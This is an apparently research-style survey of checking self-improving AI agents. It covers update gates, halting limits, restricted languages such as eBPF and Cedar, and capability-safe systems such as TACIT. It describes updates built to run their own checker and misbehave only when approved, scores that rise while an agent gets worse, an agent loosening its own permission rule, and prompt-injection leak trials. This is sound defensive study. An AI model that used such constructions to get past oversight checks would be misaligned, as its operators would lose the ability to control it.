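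*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies gates, which are checkers that accept or reject an agent's proposed updates. It proves that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else, because an update can run the gate on its own code, then behave badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. This remains true if the gate makes random decisions. Hiding the gate's code makes such an update harder to write, but the update still exists. The theorems don't cover gates that consult a person.

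A gate that demands a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, provided its proof rules are sound, but it misses infinitely many good ones. A program could list every update that has a proof, simply by generating all possible proofs. No program can list every real improvement, because some updates are improvements only because the old version would have run forever, and there is no general way to confirm that. (Proofs that a successor's own proofs are trustworthy run into a separate obstacle, Löb's theorem.)

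### Agents that always stop

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept Rice's theorem but want developers to build only AI systems that are certain to stop. Many neural networks already are, since they perform a fixed number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, and then output the result. An input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values, so somebody could in principle try them all and check each result with a "judge", a function that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. Whether the network always behaves acceptably is then "decidable, though intractable", because an input of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, has about 10^2408 possible values.

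Agents can lose this property because they contain loops. A language model generates text until it produces an end marker, which might never happen, so deployed systems cut it off after a fixed length. An agent runs the model inside another loop. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps. They suggest keeping the number of possibilities to around 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000. Checking 2^80 cases at a billion per second would still take one machine about 38 million years, or a million such machines about 38 years.

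They also propose an easier method that doesn't require anyone to analyze the network, which is to run the judge on every output and replace any unacceptable one with a harmless default. The system runs more slowly and may be less accurate. The method depends on a correct judge, and they recognize that getting one is the main practical difficulty. They stress that a system that always stops may still behave badly.

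Gumbau Mezquita replies that restricting agents to finite machines doesn't make verification practical. Checking a single finite system can still take impractically long in the worst case. And Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds on finite systems of every size. The objection about running time is stronger, because an operator whose agent stays within fixed memory needs the check to finish in a reasonable time but doesn't need a guarantee for machines of every size.

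A guarantee of stopping is also not enough to make other properties decidable if there are infinitely many possible inputs. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that, on input *n*, runs M for *n* steps and outputs 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program stops on every input, but it outputs 0 on every input if and only if M never stops. Melo and colleagues avoid this problem in their neural network example by fixing the size of the input. Their broader claim that a guarantee of stopping makes other properties decidable needs the same restriction on input size.

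### Evidence that something never happens

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who decides whether programs written by an AI assistant may run. Each decision must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. The simplest rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. If a program breaks this rule, the certificate is the number of steps after which it opens the safe, and the gatekeeper can check this by running the program for that many steps in isolation. No corresponding kind of certificate covers every program that obeys the rule, since a program that has left the safe closed for a thousand steps might open it on the next.

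For example, a program could search the even numbers from 4 upward for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists, is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10^18, so the program would pass any practical test, but only a proof of the conjecture could show that it is harmless.

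Other rules are harder to check because both compliance and violation can be hard to confirm. Suppose a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it has read. Two runs that have matched so far may differ later, and a run that seems to have published too little may only be slow. The same two problems arise for a rule that the program must eventually answer every request.

Some requirements are easier to certify because they concern something the program visibly does. If an agent must write a log entry before it changes any file on a particular task, a record of the run up to that entry is enough to show that it complied. Pérez-Acle recommends phrasing rules this way where possible. That won't help with a rule such as "never send the user's files to a stranger", which forbids an action.

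### What a time limit buys

A time limit makes such rules decidable. To find out whether a program opens the safe within its first million steps, a checker can run it for a million steps in a sandbox. For many programs, a checker could get the answer faster by reading the code, but Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can be always right and always much faster than running the program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then opens the safe if the checker approves it and does nothing if the checker rejects it. If the checker finishes well within the limit, its verdict on this program is wrong.

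Pérez-Acle built programs of this kind to defeat eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated each program for the full limit was right every time. At every limit, each of the other seven was wrong about the program built to defeat it. These seven included one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

Real computers have finite memory, which in theory makes every question about them decidable. A program with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states, so if it runs for 2^*m* steps without halting, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. But with 100 bits, that is about 10^30 steps, too many to simulate. A fast checker must therefore sometimes be wrong or decline to approve a safe program, and a conservative checker does the latter.

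Time limits also help a gate that looks for improvements. Moser and colleagues show that if a gate tests a limited number of proposals for a limited time each, it can find one that raises the score whenever there is one among them. But this is the score under the time limit, and it can rise while the agent gets worse. Here is their construction for ten tasks:

| Version | Right within the limit | Right but too slow | Wrong |
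|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| After 1 update | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| After 3 updates | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| After 5 updates | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because the first number keeps rising. Meanwhile, the agent goes from solving all ten tasks slowly to solving only five. This happens without any attempt to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally retesting with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

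### Lists that leave out some safe programs

A gatekeeper rarely needs to accept every safe program, because operators may care about only some of them, such as the routine changes their agent depends on. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can always reach a decision, accept every required program and reject every unsafe one exactly when there is a checkable list that contains all the required programs and no unsafe ones. The list may include or omit any other safe programs. For example, a checker can easily recognize two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, all of which are safe. The Linux verifier for eBPF, a restricted language for extending the kernel, also accepts only programs it can show to be safe.

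A crude checker can reject many safe machines. Pérez-Acle classified every machine of a simple type with three, four or five states, then tried a checker that accepts a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. It accepted no unsafe machines, but it accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and only 47.3% of those with five. For the rule about secrets, the simplest checker accepts only machines that publish nothing, and its acceptance rate fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These losses come from the crude checkers and not from undecidability, since an exact checker for such small machines only needs to trace which states they can reach. Designers therefore probably have much to gain from better checkers before they reach any theoretical limit.

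In a Turing-complete language, though, every sound checker fails to certify some safe programs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and, if it finds one, takes the unsafe action of opening the safe. A sound checker can never certify this program, because the program would then find the certificate and open the safe. The program therefore never finds a certificate, and it is safe. It is also only slightly longer than the checker. The programs Pérez-Acle wrote for four simple checkers each added fewer than 950 characters to the checker's code.

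A restricted language is also a list of this kind, since the checker accepts whatever a programmer can write in it. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* (Veldhuizen, 2006) studies how much such languages give up, with a focus on programs that write other programs. Ideally, a language would include every program with the desired property and no others. This is impossible for the property of always stopping. If every program in a language stops, we can number them all and write a new program that, on input *n*, runs program number *n* on *n* and adds 1 to the result. The new program always stops, but its result on input *n* differs from that of program number *n*, for every *n*, so the language can't express it.

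Even when a program has an equivalent in the restricted language, the equivalent may be hard to find. Veldhuizen proves that translating a program into a language that guarantees a property amounts to proving that the program has the property. The translation may also be much longer than the original. An ordinary program can check whether a text has an odd number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s by keeping two yes-or-no variables, but the equivalent regular expression is long, with many nested brackets. For some programs, the regular expression would be 10^100 times as long as the original, and no computable formula limits the increase. A self-improving agent that has to write in such a language must therefore do some of the work of proving its changes safe, and some improvements may be too long for it to write down.

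### Worst cases and typical programs

All these theorems are about checkers that must handle every program, including ones written to defeat them. Ordinary programs may be far easier to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and found that only 1.6% ever performed the forbidden action. Watching each program for eight steps caught every unsafe program with four instructions but missed 30.2% of those with 24. Watching for 64 steps missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and 128 steps missed none.

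For the rule about secrets, however, a test that compared outputs after a fixed time still rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs of a given length, even when it ran longer. These programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead when the test stopped.

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* proves that a fast algorithm can solve the halting problem for a share of programs that approaches 100% as the programs get larger. The result depends heavily on the type of machine. *Report on Generic Case Complexity* (2007) explains that most random programs for the machine used in the proof crash by running off the end of its memory tape before they repeat a state. Programs that people write seldom crash this way, so the theorem is little help in analyzing them.

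Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, tested language models on more realistic material, 2,328 C programs from a software verification competition. The models had to say whether each program would stop on every input. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, were nearly always right, though accuracy fell on longer programs. If a model answered that a program could run forever, it also had to describe an endless run in a format that a separate tool could check, usually in under a second. GPT-5 gave a valid description in only 41.4% of the cases where it correctly gave that answer. These models were much better at judging programs than at supplying evidence that a simple checker could accept.

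A self-improving agent's programs are neither random nor a fair sample of what people write. Because the agent keeps only what passes the checker, the checker's rare mistakes can add up. If a checker accepts one in 10,000 unsafe changes and the agent proposes 50,000 of them, about five will get through on average.

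## Programming languages restricted so that a checker can decide

No checker can be right about every program in a Turing-complete language, but language designers can help by leaving out features that make programs hard to analyze. This applies the rule of least power, which Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn recommended for the web. How much a language must leave out depends on what its checker must establish.

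### How the eBPF verifier follows a program

eBPF is a language for small programs that run inside the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Programmers use it to filter network traffic or monitor a server without changing the kernel itself. A mistake in kernel code can crash the whole machine, so before the kernel loads an eBPF program, a checker called the verifier examines it. A JIT compiler then translates accepted programs into machine code.

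The verifier first checks how control can move through the program. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), this pass rejects unreachable instructions, unbounded loops and jumps outside the program. The verifier then simulates the program without real data, recording what each register could hold at each point. The Linux kernel documentation page *eBPF verifier* gives the rules. For instance, a program can't read a register before writing to it, and adding two pointers produces an ordinary number that the program can't use as an address.

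This simplified program counts network packets by the value of one of their bytes, in a table with 100 entries:

```
if (data + 14 > data_end)    // is the packet shorter than 14 bytes?
    return 0;
i = data[12];
if (i > 99)
    return 0;
count[i] = count[i] + 1;
```

The verifier starts by treating every byte of the packet as unreadable. The first condition creates two paths, one that returns immediately and one on which the packet has at least 14 bytes, so the program may read `data[12]`. A byte can hold any value from 0 to 255, and the verifier records this range for `i`. On the path that continues past the second condition, `i` is between 0 and 99, so the last line always accesses an entry inside the table and the verifier accepts the program. Without the second condition, the verifier would reject the program, even if that byte never exceeded 99 in any packet on the network.

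Following every path separately would be impractical, since 20 independent conditions give about a million paths. The verifier therefore stores the states it has accepted at earlier visits to an instruction. If it has accepted the rest of the program for `i` between 0 and 99, and another path arrives with `i` between 5 and 10 and everything else the same, it doesn't need to check that path any further.

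Loops are harder to check. *Bounded loops in BPF programs* (Corbet, 2018) reported that the verifier at the time rejected every program containing a loop, which ruled out many useful programs. The verifier now accepts loops that it can follow to the end, but *SCEV-based Loop Analysis for the BPF Verifier* (Zingerman, 2026) explains that it still explores them one iteration at a time and stops after a million instructions. Two nested loops of 500 iterations each, with five instructions in the inner one, could exceed that limit. Programmers can instead use a special iterator, for which the verifier checks only two states regardless of the number of iterations, according to eBPF Docs. However, this requires them to rewrite ordinary C loops in a particular form.

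### A safe program that the verifier rejects

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes a program that stores two records in an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up `usize` bytes, where `usize` is between 0 and 800. The second starts at position `usize` and may take up at most `800 - usize` bytes, so it cannot go past the end of the buffer.

The verifier rejects this program because it tracks the starting position and the length separately. It records that each is between 0 and 800. Adding the ranges gives an end between 0 and 1,600, which could lie outside the buffer. The verifier cannot record that a larger starting position always means a smaller length.

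A programmer could get the program accepted by doubling the buffer to 1,600 bytes, which wastes memory. Limiting each record to 400 bytes would also work, but the program would then cut off a long first record even when the second was short.

Programmers regularly change safe programs just to get them past a checker. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports 72 changes to eBPF projects that were made only for this purpose. In 27 of them, programmers broke up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. One cache for web servers needed only two programs in principle, but its developers had to split it into seven. In 22 others, programmers changed the source so that the compiler would produce code the verifier could analyze.

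One of the rejected programs, from the networking project Cilium, used `goto` to send two paths into the same block of code. After the paths merged, the verifier no longer treated a variable as a pointer, although it still held one. The developers moved the shared block into a function and called it separately from each path. That change may well have made the program clearer to people too, but many of the other changes made programs less clear. Some developers resorted to assembly language, the kind of clumsy workaround that Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn had warned about.

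Most of the eBPF verifier rejections that programmers complain about seem to be justified. In *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026) reproduced 235 rejections from online questions, bug reports, code changes and kernel tests. The program had a bug in 191 of them. In the other 44, the source code was correct and the rejection was caused by the compiler (18), the environment (14) or the verifier (12). We can't infer from this sample how often the verifier rejects safe programs overall, because programmers report only some rejections.

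Better analysis can reduce these losses without changing the language. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes five safe programs that the verifier rejected because it followed branches that could never run. A small addition to the verifier made it accept all five without changing its verdicts on 5,563 other test configurations. The kernel proposal *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) lets programmers supply a proof when the verifier's own analysis cannot show that a program is safe. With such proofs, the verifier could accept 403 of 512 programs that it had rejected.

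### WebAssembly and checking in one pass

WebAssembly's restrictions are milder, and programs that meet them can still run forever. It is a format for compiled code that lets a browser run programs written in languages such as C. Before running a program, the browser validates it, mainly by checking that every instruction receives values of the right type.

WebAssembly instructions take their inputs from a stack and put their results back on it. These four add `i` to `total`:

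| Instruction | What the stack holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| `local.get $total` | One integer |
| `local.get $i` | Two integers |
| `i32.add` | One integer, the sum |
| `local.set $total` | Nothing |

WebAssembly's `i32.add` instruction needs two integers on the stack. If any jump could land on it, the validator would have to find every such jump and check what each one left on the stack. WebAssembly allows a jump only to the start of an enclosing loop or the end of an enclosing block. Each loop or block begins by declaring which types the stack must hold at its jump destination. The validator therefore reads the declaration before any jump that depends on it, so it can check the whole program in a single pass.

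This structure also makes fast compilation easier. *Whose baseline compiler is it anyway?* (2023) presents a compiler that translates WebAssembly in one pass and compares it with five others that use the same basic approach.

A WebAssembly program can't change its instructions after validation, because they are stored outside the memory it can write to. It can produce the text of a new program as data, but only the browser can load that program, and it validates the program first. If a self-improving agent wrote its successors in WebAssembly, each one would go through the same check. The check would establish very little about what a successor does, not even that it stays within its buffers. WebAssembly would accept the program with two records, but also a faulty version that wrote past the 800 bytes, as long as the writes stayed within the program's own memory. The browser enforces that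 boundary while the program runs.

Compiler writers do most of the extra work. The usual C cleanup code with `goto` fits WebAssembly's rules, but a loop with two entrances does not. In the BASIC program that added the numbers from 1 to 10, a jump from outside the loop to line 40 would create a second entrance. Leaning Technologies, which makes WebAssembly compilers, describes a universal but inefficient solution that adds a variable to record where to go next. Dijkstra advised against this mechanical translation.

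The compiler toolkit LLVM turns loops with several entrances into loops with one, as a comment in its *WebAssemblyFixIrreducibleControlFlow.cpp* explains, and changes only the parts of a program that need it. This step used to be so slow on some programs that LLVM had a switch to disable it. The developers removed the switch in 2026, after a fix for what their note on the change called "potentially absurd compile times". The Haskell compiler GHC has its own translation to WebAssembly, which works only for loops with a single entrance, and its documentation describes the algorithm as subtle. But a few compiler teams can do this work once for everybody, whereas each eBPF programmer has to deal with the verifier.

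### Languages in which every program stops

A total language is one in which every program eventually stops. Turner (2004), in *Total Functional Programming*, proposed a simple discipline for writing functional programs this way. Ordinary functional languages allow definitions such as this one:

```
loop n = 1 + loop n
```

The function never returns. It also undermines reasoning about programs as equations: subtracting `loop n` from both sides gives 0 = 1, and anything follows from that. The main rule in a total language is that a function may call itself only on a smaller part of its input. This function, which counts the items in a list, obeys the rule because `rest` is the list without its first item:

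```
length []           = 0
length (first:rest) = 1 + length rest
```

A function that calls itself only on the rest of a finite list must eventually reach the empty list. A checker can confirm that a function has this form by comparing the two sides of its definition, without running it. The University of Oxford's *Turner, Bird, Eratosthenes* mentions Turner's observation that most programs already have this form or a related one for endless data.

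The rule excludes some familiar programs, such as quicksort, which splits a list into smaller and larger items and then sorts each group. The groups are shorter than the original list, but they aren't parts of it in the sense that `rest` is, so a simple checker rejects the function. The programmer can get the function accepted by adding a counter that starts at the length of the list and goes down by one with each call.

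A server, or an agent that keeps taking on new tasks, isn't supposed to stop. Turner therefore gives finite data and potentially endless data different types. A program may produce an endless sequence of replies as long as it computes each one in finite time. That could suit an agent's control loop, although a call to a language model would still need a time limit.

Total languages also partly prevent an agent from getting around a ban by writing an interpreter. The agent can't write an interpreter that runs every possible program to the end, because some programs never end and everything written in a total language must. It could still write one that stops after a set number of steps, but that number can be so large that the interpreter could run for billions of years. The eBPF verifier's million-instruction limit is cruder but much more useful to an operator waiting for a result.

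### Cedar and questions for a solver

Cedar is a language from Amazon Web Services for stating who may do what in an application. A Cedar policy might let reviewers merge a change into a project if it has passed its tests:

```
permit (
    principal in Group::"reviewers",
    action == Action::"merge",
    resource
) when { resource.testsPassed };
```

Suppose somebody deletes the condition on the last line. A person might overlook this among hundreds of policies, and tests would catch it only if they included an attempt to merge a failing change. With Cedar, a tool can check whether the new policies permit any request that the old ones deny. It translates both sets of policies into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Here the solver would find a request by a reviewer to merge a change that had not passed its tests. If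 the solver finds that no such request can exist for an edit, that edit grants no new permissions.

Cedar has no loops, and users can't define recursive functions. *Cedar* (2024) credits these restrictions, together with Cedar's type checks, for a translation of policies into formulas that is "decidable, sound, and complete". In principle, the solver can always decide the formulas, and its answer also holds for the policies. Cedar's analysis therefore doesn't have to be conservative, unlike the eBPF verifier's.

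A similar comparison would be useful for an agent that may edit its own permissions. If the `tests_pass` condition in the small coding agent's rule table had been a Cedar policy, a checker could have reported that replacing it with `always` would permit failing patches before the change took effect. But Cedar can't verify that the application consults the policies before it acts, or that `testsPassed` is accurate.

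### Holzmann's rules for C

Programmers can also restrict a language by agreement. *The Power of 10* (Holzmann, 2006) proposed ten rules for safety-critical C programs at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The first bans `goto` and recursion, meaning functions that call themselves directly or through other functions. Others require a fixed upper bound on each loop's iterations, forbid requesting more memory after startup, and limit functions to about 60 lines.

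Holzmann justifies the first rule by arguing that simpler control flow makes analysis more powerful and often makes code clearer. Without recursion, a chain of function calls can't return to a function already in the chain, so a tool can add up the memory that each chain needs and find the largest total. With recursion, the total might depend on the input or have no limit.

Holzmann's rules for C resemble eBPF's restrictions, but a C compiler will still compile a program that breaks them. Holzmann kept the list short because developers were more likely to follow a few rules, and he chose rules that tools could check. For a self-improving agent, operators would have to prevent code that fails the check from running.

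### New features and mistakes in the checker

Restricted languages tend to gain features. eBPF went from no loops to several kinds of loop, and Protopopov (2025) then added jumps whose destination the program looks up while it runs. Early Fortran had similar jumps, to labels stored in variables. eBPF's jumps are more restricted because the destination must come from a table that the verifier can read in advance.

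Even so, the first version had a mistake. When several paths led to the same jump, each with its own table, the verifier could accept a destination in a different function, and a program that jumped there could crash. The patch *Enforce gotox targets against subprog bounds* (Gui, 2026) fixed this by making the verifier check every destination in each table.

An older mistake had a similar origin. *eBPF Security in the Wild* (Chen, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel function that returns either a pointer to some memory or zero. The verifier had a list of pointer types on which programs could not do arithmetic before checking for zero, but when the kernel's developers introduced a new type, they left it off the list. A program could then copy the pointer, add 1 to the copy and test whether the original was zero. If it was, the verifier recorded the copy as zero too, although it was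 1. An attacker could exploit that difference to read and write kernel memory.

Chen and colleagues collected 2,766 flaws in eBPF and related software. Of these, 520 were in the verifier, 222 in the JIT compiler, and 1,851 in the code that supports programs while they run, including the kernel functions they call. A perfect verifier would leave most of these flaws in place. The counts come mainly from records of fixes, so they also reflect where developers looked for mistakes.

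*The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) explains why the verifier is hard to get right. If it is too cautious, it rejects useful programs, so developers keep extending it to accept more. Each extension complicates a program that is already large and changes often. Moving difficult reasoning out of the kernel still leaves a checker that can have bugs. The checker for Sun's proofs has about 5,000 lines, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it, some of which let it accept false proofs. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct, though the proof assumes that the C compiler and the verifier's statement of what needs proving are correct.

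Jia and colleagues recommend dropping the separate verifier for large kernel extensions. In their system, Rex, programmers write extensions in the safe part of Rust, whose compiler checks how the extensions use memory. Rex uses a timer to stop extensions that run too long. This approach makes extensions easier to write, but adds the Rust compiler to the software that must be trusted.

### Language models writing in restricted languages

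Language models also struggle with the eBPF verifier. Zheng and colleagues gave three models 75 rejected programs to repair. A repair counted only if the verifier accepted it and it passed tests of what the program was supposed to do, so a model couldn't succeed by deleting the difficult part. The models had one attempt at each program, with either the verifier's own messages or a clearer explanation of what the verifier needed and where the program had lost it:

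| Model | Repaired with the verifier's messages | Repaired with the clearer explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | 28 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 of 75 | 8 of 75 |

The strongest models of 2026 would probably do better, but the difference between the columns suggests that part of the difficulty of working under a restriction comes from unhelpful error messages. The original messages are vague, and one of them covered nine different kinds of mistake. The verifier accounted for only 19 of Qwen3.6's 53 failures with the original messages. The rest occurred at another stage, such as compiling or passing the tests.

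Writing a useful eBPF program from scratch is harder still. In *Towards Agentic OS* (2025), generating a basic scheduler, the code that decides which program runs next, took 33 minutes and cost $6, and the result often made the computer slower. In *MorphSched* (2026), the model first describes the scheduler in a small intermediate language, then writes the actual code, which must pass simpler checks before it reaches the verifier.

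Coding agents have to produce more text when they work in unfamiliar languages, even Turing-complete ones. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) compared 2,000 attempts at the same 100 problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. Agents were most efficient in Python, and at similar rates of success they had to produce significantly more text in the less common languages. A new language designed for self-improving agents would have almost no existing programs for models to learn from, so agents might have to produce even more text in it, at least at first.

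A designer can partly avoid that drawback by checking model-written code in an existing language. In *LACUNA* (2026), a programmer leaves a gap in a program and specifies what type of value should fill it. When execution reaches the gap, a model writes code for it, and the ordinary compiler checks all of it before any of it runs. The compiler can confirm that the code produces, say, a list of file names, but not that the names are the right ones.

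A narrow language helps a checker give stronger guarantees. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes a method for checking whether model-written code in Ansible, a language for setting up computers, matches a precise statement of what the user wanted. The method works partly because loops in Ansible are usually simple, and the researchers were unsure that it would work as well elsewhere. The narrow subject also helps, because a user can state exactly which packages a computer should have and which files should exist. Nobody has a comparable vocabulary for everything a general coding agent might do.

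## Capability-safe languages: limiting what code can reach

Capability-safe languages let programs compute anything but restrict which resources they can affect. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a resource and grants access to it, and a program can affect only the resources for which it holds capabilities. A reviewer can therefore determine what a program might damage from the capabilities it could obtain, without knowing what it computes.

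### The confused deputy

Most operating systems use access lists instead. Each file has a list of who may read or write it, and the system checks the list when a program asks for the file by name. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" of how this went wrong at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to a directory called SYSX so that it could record statistics in a file there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

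The relevant part of the compiler looked roughly like this:

```
def compile(source, debug_name):
    open("SYSX/STAT").write(statistics)
    open(debug_name).write(debug_output)
```

The compiler was a deputy that acted partly on its own authority and partly on its user's, and it had no way to specify which one to use. Making it refuse certain file names wouldn't have helped much, since SYSX held other sensitive files and some users had a right to write there. The system's developers let programs choose between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

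With capabilities, the user passes the file itself instead of its name:

```
def compile(source, debug_file):
    stat_file.write(statistics)
    debug_file.write(debug_output)
```

The compiler holds `stat_file` from the start. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler, so the attack fails without any check on names.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for permission that a program exercises without selecting it. Most coding agents have a great deal of it. A shell command that an agent runs can usually access any file its user can, including files unrelated to the task.

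### How references spread

In the object-capability model, a capability is an ordinary reference from one object in a program to another. Code can get a reference by starting with it, by creating the object it refers to, or by receiving it from an object the code is already connected to. Code can't turn a number or a piece of text into a reference. As Miller and colleagues explain, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has references to both.

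Passing references therefore never connects two groups of objects that had no connection before. If no path of references links an agent's code to the payroll database when the program starts, none will exist later, whatever the agent computes. Rice's theorem rules out predicting exactly which references a program will pass, but a reviewer can safely assume that the program will use every path it could use. This assumption is conservative because the program may never use some of those paths.

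Capabilities can be revoked. Alice can give Bob a small forwarding object that passes his requests to Carol until Alice switches it off. When she does, anyone Bob has shared it with loses access too. An operator could use a forwarder to give an agent access to a code repository for a single task. Researchers used to think revocation was impossible, but Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that the proofs of this considered only how permissions were arranged.

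Dennis and Van Horn introduced capabilities in 1966, for computers that ran several programs at once. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) presents E, a programming language built on capabilities. E is meant for programs whose parts may be malicious, as may the machines they run on.

### What Joe-E removes from Java

E was a new language, but Joe-E is a subset of Java. Mettler, Wagner and Close, in *Joe-E* (2010), illustrate it with a log to which other code can only add entries:

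```
public final class Log {
    private final StringBuilder content = new StringBuilder();
    public void write(String s) { content.append(s); }
}
```

In Joe-E, a reviewer who has read only this class knows that no other code can change or delete an entry. In ordinary Java, the reviewer would have to read the whole program, for several reasons:

- Reflection, which lets a program inspect and alter its own objects while running, can ignore the word `private` and hand over `content`.
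- Native methods, written in another language, can do anything at all.
- A global variable can make an object available to every part of the program.
- Java's standard library lets any code write to any file that the program can reach, including the one where the log ends up.

Joe-E removes native methods and reflection's access to private fields, allows only immutable data in global variables, and offers only a safe subset of the library. The features it restricts cause much the same problem as GOTO, since a jump anywhere in a program could invalidate reasoning about a single loop.

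Unchecked casts are dangerous for a similar reason. A cast makes the compiler treat a value as a different type. C lets a program cast any integer to a pointer, which amounts to forging a reference. A language without such casts can still compute the same functions.

The restrictions also make it easier to use untrusted code. Mettler and colleagues describe an image-decoding plugin that receives an array of bytes, returns another, and can keep nothing between calls. Even a malicious plugin can only produce a wrong picture. It can't send the image anywhere or interfere with the next one.

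Joe-E is meant for new programs, and most existing Java code would break its rules. Programmers can combine Joe-E with ordinary Java, but any ordinary Java becomes part of the trusted base because it can still use the features that Joe-E removes.

### Tracking capabilities in types

Confining a program isn't enough to protect a secret if the program needs both the secret and a way to communicate. Suppose an agent has to summarize confidential contracts, and the model that controls it runs on another company's servers. The agent may read the contracts and may send text to the model, but it must not send the contracts to the model.

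*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called TACIT. The agent acts by writing short Scala 3 programs, and a compiler checks each one before it runs. A function's type lists the capabilities the function can use. If a function writes to a file `out`, its type includes `out`, and so does the type of any function that calls it. A function with an empty list is pure, meaning it can compute a result but can't affect anything else.

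TACIT wraps the contents of confidential files in a container called `Classified`. The agent can process what is inside only by supplying a pure function:

```
val secret = readClassified("key.txt")
secret.map(s => s.length)              // accepted
secret.map(s => { out.write(s); s })   // rejected
```

The second line produces a number, which stays in its own container. The compiler rejects the third line because the function uses `out`. If the agent prints a container, the user sees its contents but the agent sees only asterisks. To summarize a contract, the agent's program can send the container to a separate, trusted model, which returns the summary in another container.

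The compiler also limits how long a capability lasts. An agent can request access to a folder for one block of code, and the compiler rejects any attempt to return that access from the block, even if the access is hidden inside a function.

All this depends on accurate types. An unchecked cast could relabel a function that writes to a file as pure, and reflection could call a method without the compiler detecting it. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a safe mode that forbids both. Joe-E had to ban global capabilities, but TACIT's better analysis makes that ban unnecessary because a function that uses a global capability must list it in its type.

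The trusted base includes the Scala compiler, the program that runs the compiled code, the trusted model, and about 1,000 lines of reusable library code. The basic type system has machine-checked proofs, but Odersky and colleagues note that safe mode as a whole still needs a proof. The types also don't cover timing leaks or ordinary commands that the agent starts outside Scala.

### TACIT's results

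Odersky and colleagues tested whether two models would reveal secrets such as passwords from a sample software project. In 120 trials per model, they combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in text the model will read. In another 11 trials, the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. They ran every trial twice, once with the secrets in `Classified` containers and once with them as plain text.

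| Model | Trials without a leak, containers | Trials without a leak, plain text | Ordinary tasks done, containers | Ordinary tasks done, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Without the containers, Claude leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11. Eight of MiniMax's leaks came from the 11 trials with a malicious user. The containers evidently didn't stop the models from doing useful work, but the large improvement in Claude's task score may be an artifact, because with plain-text secrets Claude often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

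A perfect score on 131 trials would be weak evidence of safety by itself, since a new attack might succeed. The types give a stronger reason for confidence because the compiler applies the same rule to every program, whatever led the model to write it.

Writing restricted Scala seems to have done little harm to agents' performance on two benchmarks. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. At most 8% of the programs needed another attempt after a compiler or run-time error. Odersky and colleagues attribute the gains to clearer data formats and the compiler's error messages, so the higher scores aren't evidence that restricting capabilities helps by itself. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs, MiniMax's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%, a difference of five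 bugs.

They also compared TACIT with CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. CaMeL uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted data. An interpreter for a small part of Python runs the plan and tracks where each value came from. TACIT instead checks the code before it runs, so agents can use most of Scala, whereas CaMeL doesn't let them define their own functions.

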